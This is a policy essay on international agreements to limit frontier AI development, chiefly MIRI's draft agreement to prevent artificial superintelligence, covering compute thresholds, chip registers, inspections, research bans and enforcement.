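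Audits matter because they can raise p. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". A suspicious rival can learn from reports what a company or government claims to be doing, and from independent audits whether somebody other than the developer agrees. Verification lets the rival check for itself, which matters most when it trusts neither the developer nor the auditor. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty provides a good deal of auditing but less reporting and verification, so it would probably raise p less than its long list of tests suggests.

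The argument's weak point is its choice of scores. If racing ahead alone is worth 7.5 instead of 6, restraint is the better choice only when p is above 80 per cent. If it is worth 9, racing is better however trustworthy the rival is, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) hold a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect AI to increase a state's power significantly, and think this is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it. The Existential Risk Observatory left the danger of an obedient superintelligence outside the treaty's scope, but a government that hopes to own one has the strongest motive to race.

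Good audits could still help in that harder case, because the two states face the choice repeatedly. Suppose the scores are monthly, with racing alone worth 9, and an agreement lasts two years. A state that keeps to it scores 8 a month, or 192 over the two years. A state that cheats scores 9 a month until its rival finds out, and 3 a month once both are racing. It comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than 20 of the 24 months. Frequent audits would make that very difficult, so a cheating state would probably end up with a lower score. The argument fails, however, if a few months' lead is enough to win permanently, since the rival could not then punish the cheating. The dispute between Martin and Kelly and their critics is probably less about game theory than about whether such a decisive lead is possible.

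China's score for mutual restraint may also be lower than America's. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the table, such a threat lowers China's score for racing without raising its score for restraint. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty should suit China better than a low ceiling on compute, because it would stop the leader first and let a follower nearly catch up. This would also make it harder to win support for the treaty in Washington while American companies are ahead.

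When the Existential Risk Observatory announced the treaty, a commenter argued that dominant states rarely give up an advantage or accept burdens they see as disproportionate, citing the struggle to agree on carbon cuts. The commenter added that the United States was less willing to cooperate at the Paris AI summit of 2025 than it had been in Seoul the year before. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. The treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose concerns safety, so it would need trade benefits attached for that finding to apply.

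Relations have improved a little since then. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese business outlet, reported in November that the two countries had held a government-to-government dialogue on AI, apparently their first, and had turned their talks into a formal bilateral mechanism. Regular talks fall far short of admitting each other's auditors, but they would be the obvious place to agree on which test results should worry both sides.

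### A duty to act before a treaty exists

Some lawyers want international law to move faster than these negotiations. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (September 2026) that technology leaders' own warnings about the dangers of AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent.

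Company leaders' warnings have some legal as well as political value. Under the precautionary principle, which began in environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to guard against serious harm. A government whose leading developers have publicly warned of catastrophe would find it hard to plead ignorance of the risk. Lawyers dispute how far the principle binds states outside environmental matters, and even if it does bind them, it would require only reasonable measures. Other governments could criticise a state that did nothing, but they would need a treaty to insist on audits above 10²⁵ FLOP or on a right for its institute to halt a training run.

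## The MIRI draft: reporting and approval of training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of the drafts, would require a company in any member country to get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before starting a medium-sized training run. This would let a foreign inspector block any such run. Larger runs would be illegal.

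Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who wrote the draft, work at MIRI. They think it unlikely that anyone will learn to control ASI before somebody builds it, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary. They admit that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets.

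### From a treaty to an agreement

The text changed a good deal within a few months. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an early draft in August 2025, with sixteen articles and a central international agency modelled on the IAEA. In September a treaty text appeared online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduces that text, offers it as an illustration by people who are "not well-versed in international law". The November paper has fifteen articles and gives the United States and China most of the power that the September text gave to an agency. A later revision moved the numerical limits from Article IV to the definitions.

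The drafters also stopped calling it a treaty. The name makes little legal difference, since a binding agreement between states is a treaty whatever its title. The change of verb matters more. Under Article I in *If Anyone Builds It*, each party "shall not" develop or deploy ASI, whereas in the paper each party "does not". Governments often avoid "shall" in texts they do not want to be binding, so negotiators would probably restore it.

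Otherwise Article I is nearly the same in both versions. Each party must prevent the development of ASI in its jurisdiction and may not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". It must help other parties' reasonable efforts to stop such work in countries outside the agreement, or at least not obstruct them. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI without supervision. Scher and colleagues consider this promise stronger than the NPT's. They think it has to be, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and even one ASI anywhere would be unacceptable.

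### A presumption in place of a test

Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* defines ASI as any AI with such superhuman thinking that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test a model for this ability, and a positive result would come too late to prevent the harm. The draft therefore provides that any development that breaks the training limits without the international agency's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

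This presumption solves a problem with ControlAI's bans, which required an official to judge the capabilities of a system that did not exist yet. Under the MIRI draft, the official only has to show that somebody used too much computation without permission. The draft gives the developer no way to rebut the presumption, so a university that trained an unauthorised weather model above the ceiling would count as pursuing ASI, however harmless its purpose.

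The presumption could make it easier for a rival government to justify an attack. Article XII of the paper allows a state party, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" in breach of the training limits and several other articles. Without the presumption, the rival government would have to prove that aim. Article XII does require the response to be necessary and proportionate, which should protect people who train weather forecasting models. In national criminal law, many courts would object to a presumption of guilt that the accused cannot challenge, so legislators would do better to make the unauthorised run itself the offence.

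### What counts towards the limits

The numerical limits are the same in the September text and the paper. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about an H100 chip.

| Training compute | Rule | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No international oversight | Up to 3 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior report and approval | 3 to 320 |
| Above 10²³ FLOP in post-training | Ban | More than 32 |
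| Above 10²⁴ FLOP in any training run | Ban | More than 320 |

The ceiling equals Miotti and Wasil's, but it applies only to new training. Companies could keep running their existing models, so a government that joined would not have to take chatbots away from its citizens. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so nobody could lawfully train either model again. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling, by 2025.

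Scher and colleagues chose a low compute ceiling because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models at the ceiling more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Their precedent for a limit below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Developers would give up less, since they could keep their old models.

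The counting rule is better than Miotti and Wasil's, which counted only 32-bit operations, because a company could not get under the ceiling by changing the number format. Under the September definitions, a developer counts either the operations it performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A company that trained in 8 bits would have to count every operation, and one that trained in 32 bits would have to count each as more than one.

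Under the September definitions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count as training runs, as do large searches for the best training settings if they change a model's parameters. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect counts as post-training. The lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would therefore apply to further training of every existing leading model, so a company could adjust such a model but could not double the compute originally used to train it.

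The definitions leave unclear whether the compute from successive runs on one model is added together. If a company trained an existing model for 9 × 10²² FLOP, stopped, and started again the next month, it would need approval each time because each run exceeds 10²² FLOP, so an alert inspector could refuse the second run. But a developer who kept every run just under 10²² FLOP could repeat it a hundred times without reporting anything. A rule that added together all training on the same model would close this gap. Methods that do not change the parameters, such as better prompting, do not count.

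### A training run under Article IV

Suppose a company in France wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about 160 H100s 90 days. Under the draft, France must report the run before it starts to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agency that administers the agreement. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. CTB staff may examine the data on site under supervision, and a log records their access. The CTB can refuse the run solely because France did not give them enough access.

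The American and Chinese inspectors must also be at the facility in person. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB keeps. Both must approve in writing before training can start, and either can require changes. The inspectors may not take away storage devices or data.

The CTB may monitor the run while it is under way and request checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) as well as the finished model. The company may make small changes that the CTB approved in advance, but it must report each one. If the monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the CTB can pause the run or a whole class of runs. Being able to pause a class is an improvement on the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which the leading company would stop while its competitors caught up.

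The CTB can also exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exempt runs may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under CTB oversight, and Article IV sets no upper limit for them. In the supervised band, the CTB may instead grant a "presumption of approval". Article IV doesn't make clear whether that presumption binds the two inspectors. If it does not, a Chinese or American inspector could still hold up a cancer-screening model that the CTB had cleared.

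Article IV originally required reports only for runs between the two thresholds, which left out exempt runs above the upper threshold. The revised wording requires reports for any run above the lower threshold, including those exempt runs.

### From one agency to two governments

Approval worked differently in the September draft from *If Anyone Builds It*. Article IV gave the decision to the ISIA, the international agency the treaty would create.

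| | September 2025 text | November 2025 paper and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run | The ISIA | An American and a Chinese inspector, each in writing |
| If nobody answers | Approval after 30 days, unless the ISIA takes more time | No approval |
| Who sees the report | The ISIA alone, unless it finds a violation | The CTB, the United States and China |
| Permitted methods | No list | Only those on the whitelist |
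| Who can grant exemptions | The ISIA, after a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | The CTB, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

Under the September text, the ISIA could extend its 30-day deadline as often as it liked, so the text was not lenient in practice. But the government of a company kept waiting could appeal to the agency's director or to the Executive Council. The paper omits both the deadline and the appeal.

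The main reason for the change is distrust. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They think neither would rely on an agency for its security, so each will insist on checking for itself. They cite American and Soviet precedents, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START agreements, under which each side was responsible for verifying the other. They also want to centralise as little as possible, so that neither government gives up more autonomy than necessary or has to curb its existing intelligence work.

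This reasoning is persuasive for the United States and China. An American president could hardly rely on a third country's approval of Chinese training runs to assure Congress that China was keeping its promises. But the reasoning only justifies letting each country's inspectors see the other's runs. It does not justify requiring both countries to approve a French run, which could have gone to the CTB or to a French regulator under CTB supervision.

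### What remains of a national licence

Article IV creates all the powers of a licensing authority, since an inspector can withhold approval or require changes, and the CTB can order a pause. Developers would therefore in effect need a licence, although the French government would not be the one issuing it.

France would still have to pass laws requiring its companies to notify the government well before a run, wait for both signatures, admit the inspectors, hand over checkpoints and obey pause orders. France could also require its own licence, because nothing in Article IV prevents a state from refusing a run that both inspectors would accept, but that licence could not authorise a run without both signatures.

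A national regulator normally has to give reasons for a refusal, and the company can challenge them in court. Article IV requires the inspectors to compare the code with the whitelist, but it does not limit refusals to code that fails this check, or require the inspectors to give a reason. A French court would probably have no jurisdiction over a Chinese official acting under an international agreement. France could raise a dispute under Article XI, but if it could not settle the dispute with the country concerned, the case would go to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.

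Commercial motives could easily affect such decisions. A Chinese inspector might refuse an American run to help a Chinese competitor, but the American inspector could do the same in return, which should deter them both. A country without an inspector, such as France, could not retaliate. The American and Chinese governments could also approve each other's runs and exemptions generously while delaying everyone else's.

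This is almost the reverse of Trager and colleagues' design. Under Article X, the CTB gives the United States and China everything it receives or generates and "does not filter or withhold information" from them, which removes the "firewall" that Trager and colleagues put around a company's secrets. Other parties have no such right, so the French government might learn less about training runs in Germany than the US and Chinese governments would.

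Article X doesn't fit well with Article IV, which requires protection against copying or unauthorised disclosure of the training data and forbids inspectors from removing any of it. If CTB staff only read the data on site, the CTB may not have "received" it, and so would have no data to pass on. The training code is harder to withhold, since it is part of the report. Negotiators would need to decide which article prevails.

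The whitelist should somewhat reduce the damage from a leak. If a run may use only methods that the CTB has already approved, its code should contain few secrets about how to train a better model. The data would still be valuable, as would the engineering that makes a run cheap and reliable. Companies would probably still object strongly, and Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaks among the plan's drawbacks.

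The MIRI draft partly answers the complaints of other countries by letting the Executive Council admit more members. It deliberately leaves open which ones, on the expectation that governments with large armies or economies will join only if it serves their interests. According to the draft, the United States and China together could persuade nearly everyone else through security guarantees, access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions. That may be right about small countries, but Britain, France, India and Japan would surely demand seats before they let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, and each new seat would add another veto.

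### Vetoes on inspections and thresholds

The Executive Council acts only by consensus, and each of its members can veto any CTB decision. The Council also appoints and can dismiss the Director-General. Scher and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can decide most questions by majority vote. The resemblance is slight while the Council has two members, because neither could outvote the other.

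The MIRI draft lets the Council change the thresholds, whereas Miotti and Wasil left open who could do so. The CTB proposes changes, and either government can veto them. In an emergency the Director-General can lower a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A government that opposed the lower threshold could therefore wait for it to expire. Still, a company could always find out which threshold applied, and an emergency order could stop a run that was about to become dangerous.

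The consensus rule is a bigger problem for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to sites where a party suspects cheating. Under Article X, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and each country can receive at most 20 such visits a year. But the Council must approve each visit unanimously, so if China suspected a secret American data centre, the United States could block the inspection.

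Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention's voting rule is the reverse. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against them, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The MIRI draft could copy this rule for third countries, but its Council has only two members, so nobody could vote in a dispute between them. Article XI has the same weakness. The Council also decides whether a state has broken the agreement, so as drafted, neither of the two most important parties could be found in breach without its own consent. If one suspected the other, it would have to rely on its intelligence services, and then on withdrawal or the forcible measures in Article XII.

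### A register of chips

Because a company could avoid the approval process by training on undeclared chips, Article V gives each state party 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and requires an update every 90 days. This is a true declaration, made by a state to an international body on a fixed timetable, and its threshold is more precise than Miotti and Wasil's "large concentrations". Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would have to be registered.

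Scher and colleagues justify the number 16 by working out what somebody could train with a cluster just small enough to stay off the register. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the chips achieve half of that speed. Sixteen of them then manage

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Under the more cautious assumptions used earlier (16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent of top speed), the figures are 18 days and five years. In either case, someone with 16 unregistered chips could easily evade the duty to report a run, but would need years to reach the ceiling.

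The post-training ceiling is much less secure. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the same 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. A small group could take a strong model whose weights are public, train it beyond the legal limit in under three months, and never appear on the register. Scher's August draft set the threshold at 8 H100-equivalents, which would double the time to about five months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the CTB may have to return to 8, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

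The MIRI draft acknowledges that smaller clusters are harder to find. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably locate ones with 10,000. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 chips and expected to be very difficult below 100. Power use explains much of the difference. One H100 draws roughly as much electricity as a home, as Scher pointed out in August, and 16 could go unnoticed in an office. To find small clusters, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians.

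Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything. Some universities would, since MIRI describes a cluster of that size as typical of a well-funded university laboratory.

Besides registration, Article V would require clusters to be housed in facilities that the CTB can monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. A laboratory with 40 chips might have to move them into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would also make a "reasonable effort" to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a new cluster from loose chips.

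The drafters want to find old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A large hidden cluster could train a model above the ceiling however many registered chips existed elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure either superpower.

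### Chip factories and running models

Article VI keeps the register up to date by tracking new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. This is manageable because, by the paper's estimate, probably only two or three plants can make the type of chip used in most AI processors. A plant that the CTB cannot monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still remotely rent chips located in a member state, under the same monitoring as everyone else.

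The rules on chip-making machines are stricter than those on chips. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left would have a supply for much longer. Article VI therefore contains no presumption in favour of selling the machines, even to parties, and the Executive Council may limit total production of AI chips each year.

Under Article VII, inspectors monitor how the registered chips are used, mainly to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do work). In a large training run, groups of chips process different data and must exchange results at every step, so they need very fast connections. Inference needs far less communication. If inspectors slow the links between groups of chips, the chips can still serve customers but become very inefficient for training a large model. Scher warned in August that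 this might fail if developers got better at training across slow connections, which is one reason the agreement also restricts some research.

Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see if they get the same result. Repeating only a sample lets them spot a false record with fairly little computation. If the CTB cannot be sure what a set of chips is doing, the owner must turn them off. The verification methods may include a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips. If chipmakers built one, the United States and China could agree to shut down a data centre in another country without sending anyone there.

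At sensitive sites such as military facilities, Article VII allows less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring, which the MIRI draft concedes other countries might find unfair. This provision is hard to reconcile with Article IV, which makes no exception for military training runs and requires both inspectors to be in the building. A defence ministry would surely argue that Article VII applies.

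### Objections to the monitoring regime

Critics can reasonably worry that a state with a list of every large computer, and officials monitoring how each is used, will be tempted to abuse that power. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient ASI might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They may be right, but the state could still abuse its power. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and openness about how officials use their powers. Each country would have to write these safeguards into its own laws, and some of the countries that the agreement needs have little interest in limiting their own police.

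Others may think the draft too permissive because it does not require states to destroy their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors could use 100,000 H100s to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in about a month. Other states would have that long to notice and react. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips and the factories would extend this "breakout time" to a decade or more. They decided against it because chips have many valuable uses and they believe monitoring can work. Keeping the chips makes the agreement easier to sign, but peace would then depend on governments making very quick decisions in a crisis.

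A more serious problem is that the draft assumes nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. It says that, as of August 2025, existing systems were not obviously capable enough for inference alone to bring ASI much closer, so it concentrates on training and lets companies keep using the models they have. It warns that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. Limits on new training would leave those models running, and Article VII offers few ways to tell whether a company is using one to serve customers or to develop its successor.

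The conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, July 2026), still claims that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". That claim was stronger when Scher and colleagues first made it in November 2025.

MIRI's proposed route to an agreement also builds in delay. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and by tracking chips at home. Next they would tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. This order makes political sense because a government can announce a run without letting a rival veto it. But each year spent on the early steps would give companies time to train more capable models, which the eventual agreement would allow them to keep.

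## The MIRI draft: bans on AI research

A ceiling on training compute doesn't stop developers from looking for ways to use their permitted compute more efficiently. Article VIII of the MIRI draft therefore restricts some research directly, and Article IX obliges each state party to penalise people and organisations that carry it out. The other drafts concentrate on training runs and finished models. ControlAI's ban on using AI to improve AI comes closest to a research ban, but the MIRI draft would also stop a mathematician working alone on a better training algorithm.

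### How fast a fixed ceiling loosens

Scher and colleagues argue that a ceiling alone would fail because researchers keep improving algorithms and data. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. Anson Ho and colleagues made that estimate in 2024, mainly from pre-training (a model's first large training run) between 2012 and 2023. If the trend continued for three years, a run at the ceiling would match one that would have needed

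10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

when the agreement took effect.

The chip register, which covers clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, would weaken at the same pace. To keep covering the same capabilities, the cutoff would have to drop to about five H100-equivalents after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually, and they think it would be wrong for governments to monitor those even if they could.

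Steady progress would give governments some warning, but a sudden advance might not. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues also worry about alternatives to deep learning, today's dominant method, because these would probably need far less compute and could stay below any limit.

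Later estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two from 2025, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold and Gundlach and colleagues estimated around threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, gives a much higher estimate. It puts the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score at between 16-fold and 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the central number deserves little weight. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* found a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a score plausible, but thought it overstated how much the algorithms had improved.

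Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress in a controlled experiment. They trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out post-training and the companies' unpublished methods, which would probably both raise the figure.

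| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.9-fold | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MIRI's forecast, if the rate lasted | 20-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The ceiling itself might slow these gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Researchers who could never legally exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would benefit less from such methods and find them harder to discover. Davidson thinks the effect on companies' progress today is small, but those companies can test their ideas at full scale. A ceiling would probably provide more time than the table suggests.

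AI progress can speed up abruptly, as it did at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models predict unseen text after pre-training. The measure is perplexity, a model's uncertainty about what comes next, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

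These data cannot replace the threefold figure, because perplexity falls with more compute as well as with better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI finally scaling up pre-training after two years of failure and applying the research it had accumulated in that time almost at once. If so, part of the jump came from larger runs, which the MIRI draft would ban anyway, and the new pace may not last. The episode still supports Scher and colleagues' worry about sudden advances, since even ordinary research can build up unseen and take effect within months.

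A limit on one part of training also pushes developers towards the others. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. It also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning and to use the time to find better training methods. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning towards its compute limits, so developers could not use it to get around them. Only a restriction on research would stop developers from looking for better training methods.

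Governments could instead keep lowering the ceiling, as the draft allows. To offset threefold yearly progress, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. That is less than half the level at which the draft starts to require approval, and a single H100 could pass it in about four months. Lowering the ceiling could reasonably replace a research ban for a few years, but it would work poorly over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

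### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- ways to spread training over many sites so that it could escape monitored facilities, or to evade the compute limits
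- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip research is on the list because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide, and new manufacturing methods could let people make chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch. Article VIII permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities.

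The September 2025 version, Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It*, was much broader. It restricted any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, with no exemption for applied work. A philosopher's program for formal reasoning could have fallen under it. The newer wording would be easier for universities to accept, but it depends on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", which the draft does not define. Few people would call a method that cuts training compute by a fifth dramatic, but five such methods together would cut it to about a third. The commentary calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is wider than the clause it explains.

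The clause is also unclear about whether it covers work on data. Article II defines the methods used to create frontier models as including data curation and data generation, but the newer Article VIII no longer uses that defined phrase. A ban that left out data could miss what Patel and Han's results suggest is the larger source of progress in pre-training, but including data could catch people who clean up text from the web.

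The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) has a Research Controls division, to which every state party sends a representative. The division classifies restricted work as "controlled" or "prohibited" (the September text used "Banned" instead of "prohibited"). Controlled work may continue, but the state must monitor it and make it available to the division. The state must not conduct prohibited work and must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Article VIII gives no initial list and no criteria for choosing between the categories, so the division could make the agreement very strict or fairly mild without changing the treaty's text.

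Researchers can ask the division whether the ban covers their work, but it has no deadline for answering. The division can also change what the ban covers, under the same vetoes and 30-day emergency orders that apply to the compute thresholds. Emergency powers make sense here because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. But they could make a lawful project illegal overnight, so national laws would need to protect people who had not yet heard of the change.

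Article VIII has no express exemption for safety research, which is surprising in an agreement meant to last until scientists learn to align ASI with human interests. Methods for making a model follow instructions reliably can also make it more capable, so the division could prohibit them under the first category. The drafters presumably want safety research to continue, and the text should protect it.

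### What a state would have to enact

Under Article IX, each state party must create or empower a domestic agency that stays in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics so that they know the rules, penalises people and organisations that conduct restricted research, and provides a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. The state must also pass or amend any laws the agency needs to impose penalties.

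Article IX requires penalties that are proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter it, but it doesn't name a penalty, set a minimum or require a criminal offence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires penal legislation. A state could comply with Article IX through administrative fines if they were large enough. In a comment that serves as advice to negotiators, Scher and colleagues write that the penalties "may need to be severe" and cite the fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

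The text also does not require intent, so a state could punish a researcher who did not know that a result was restricted. The reporting system for accidental discoveries suggests that the drafters would want to spare people who come forward, but the text grants them no immunity. Without immunity, a frightened scientist might delete the result or, worse, keep it secret.

Article VIII forbids state parties to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. Scher and colleagues included this list so that each state would stop its own part of work that crosses borders, as when a company in one country hires somebody in another to operate chips in a third. But the list binds only the states themselves, and their duty to stop private people covers only conducting prohibited research. Unless negotiators change the wording, a government could argue that it need not stop a private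 journal from publishing such research, because publishing a paper is not conducting research.

In a footnote to the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest expanding crimes against humanity to cover anybody who knowingly tries to build ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". Intent comes up nowhere else in the research provisions, and the suggestion is not part of the agreement. It would require amending the Rome Statute of 1998, which governs the International Criminal Court. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, so its prosecutor would have great difficulty reaching most leading researchers. The test would also be hard to meet, since most people who try to build ASI believe that it will benefit humanity.

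### Finding forbidden research

A scientist can develop an algorithm on a laptop, so the CTB would have to find prohibited research mainly by watching people. Article IX suggests three methods. American and Chinese officials could interview current researchers in neighbouring fields and people who used to work on restricted topics. The CTB could monitor where those people work, and the September version of Article IX, in *If Anyone Builds It*, added their "whereabouts". Auditors from the two countries could also work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

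Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier AI research depends on few people. They count 2,708 contributors named in the announcements and papers for six leading models and estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But roughly 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, about a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions more know the basics. A government could monitor 5,000 people, although most would resent it, but not everyone capable of having a useful idea.

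The checks on training runs help a little. Inspectors compare the code for medium-sized runs with a list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven hours on one H100, and that was enough to distinguish better recipes from worse ones. Research can also be cheap. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speed record for training NanoGPT, a small language model, costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

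Whistleblowers are therefore more important for research than for large data centres, which satellites can find. Article X protects anybody who in good faith gives a government or the coalition credible information about a violation, as well as their relatives and close associates. States must prevent retaliation against them, treat as void any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offer them asylum. Miotti and Wasil's draft requires protection but does not specify what it should include. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but worried that this would look like bribing citizens to betray their countries.

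Two provisions weaken the draft's protection of whistleblowers. A state that punishes a whistleblower breaks the agreement, but the American and Chinese governments can each block a finding against themselves. A researcher's own government may also oversee interviews, to guard against misconduct by foreign officials. This safeguard is fair, but few employees of a secret state project would reveal its existence with their government listening.

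### Force against a private laboratory

Article XII allows a state party to act against "a State or other actor", including a company or private research group, and a breach of Article VIII can be grounds for action. The listed measures are cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, military attacks on AI hardware and the disabling of particular facilities. Except in emergencies, states should first try milder steps such as sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, which they can direct at individual companies and researchers.

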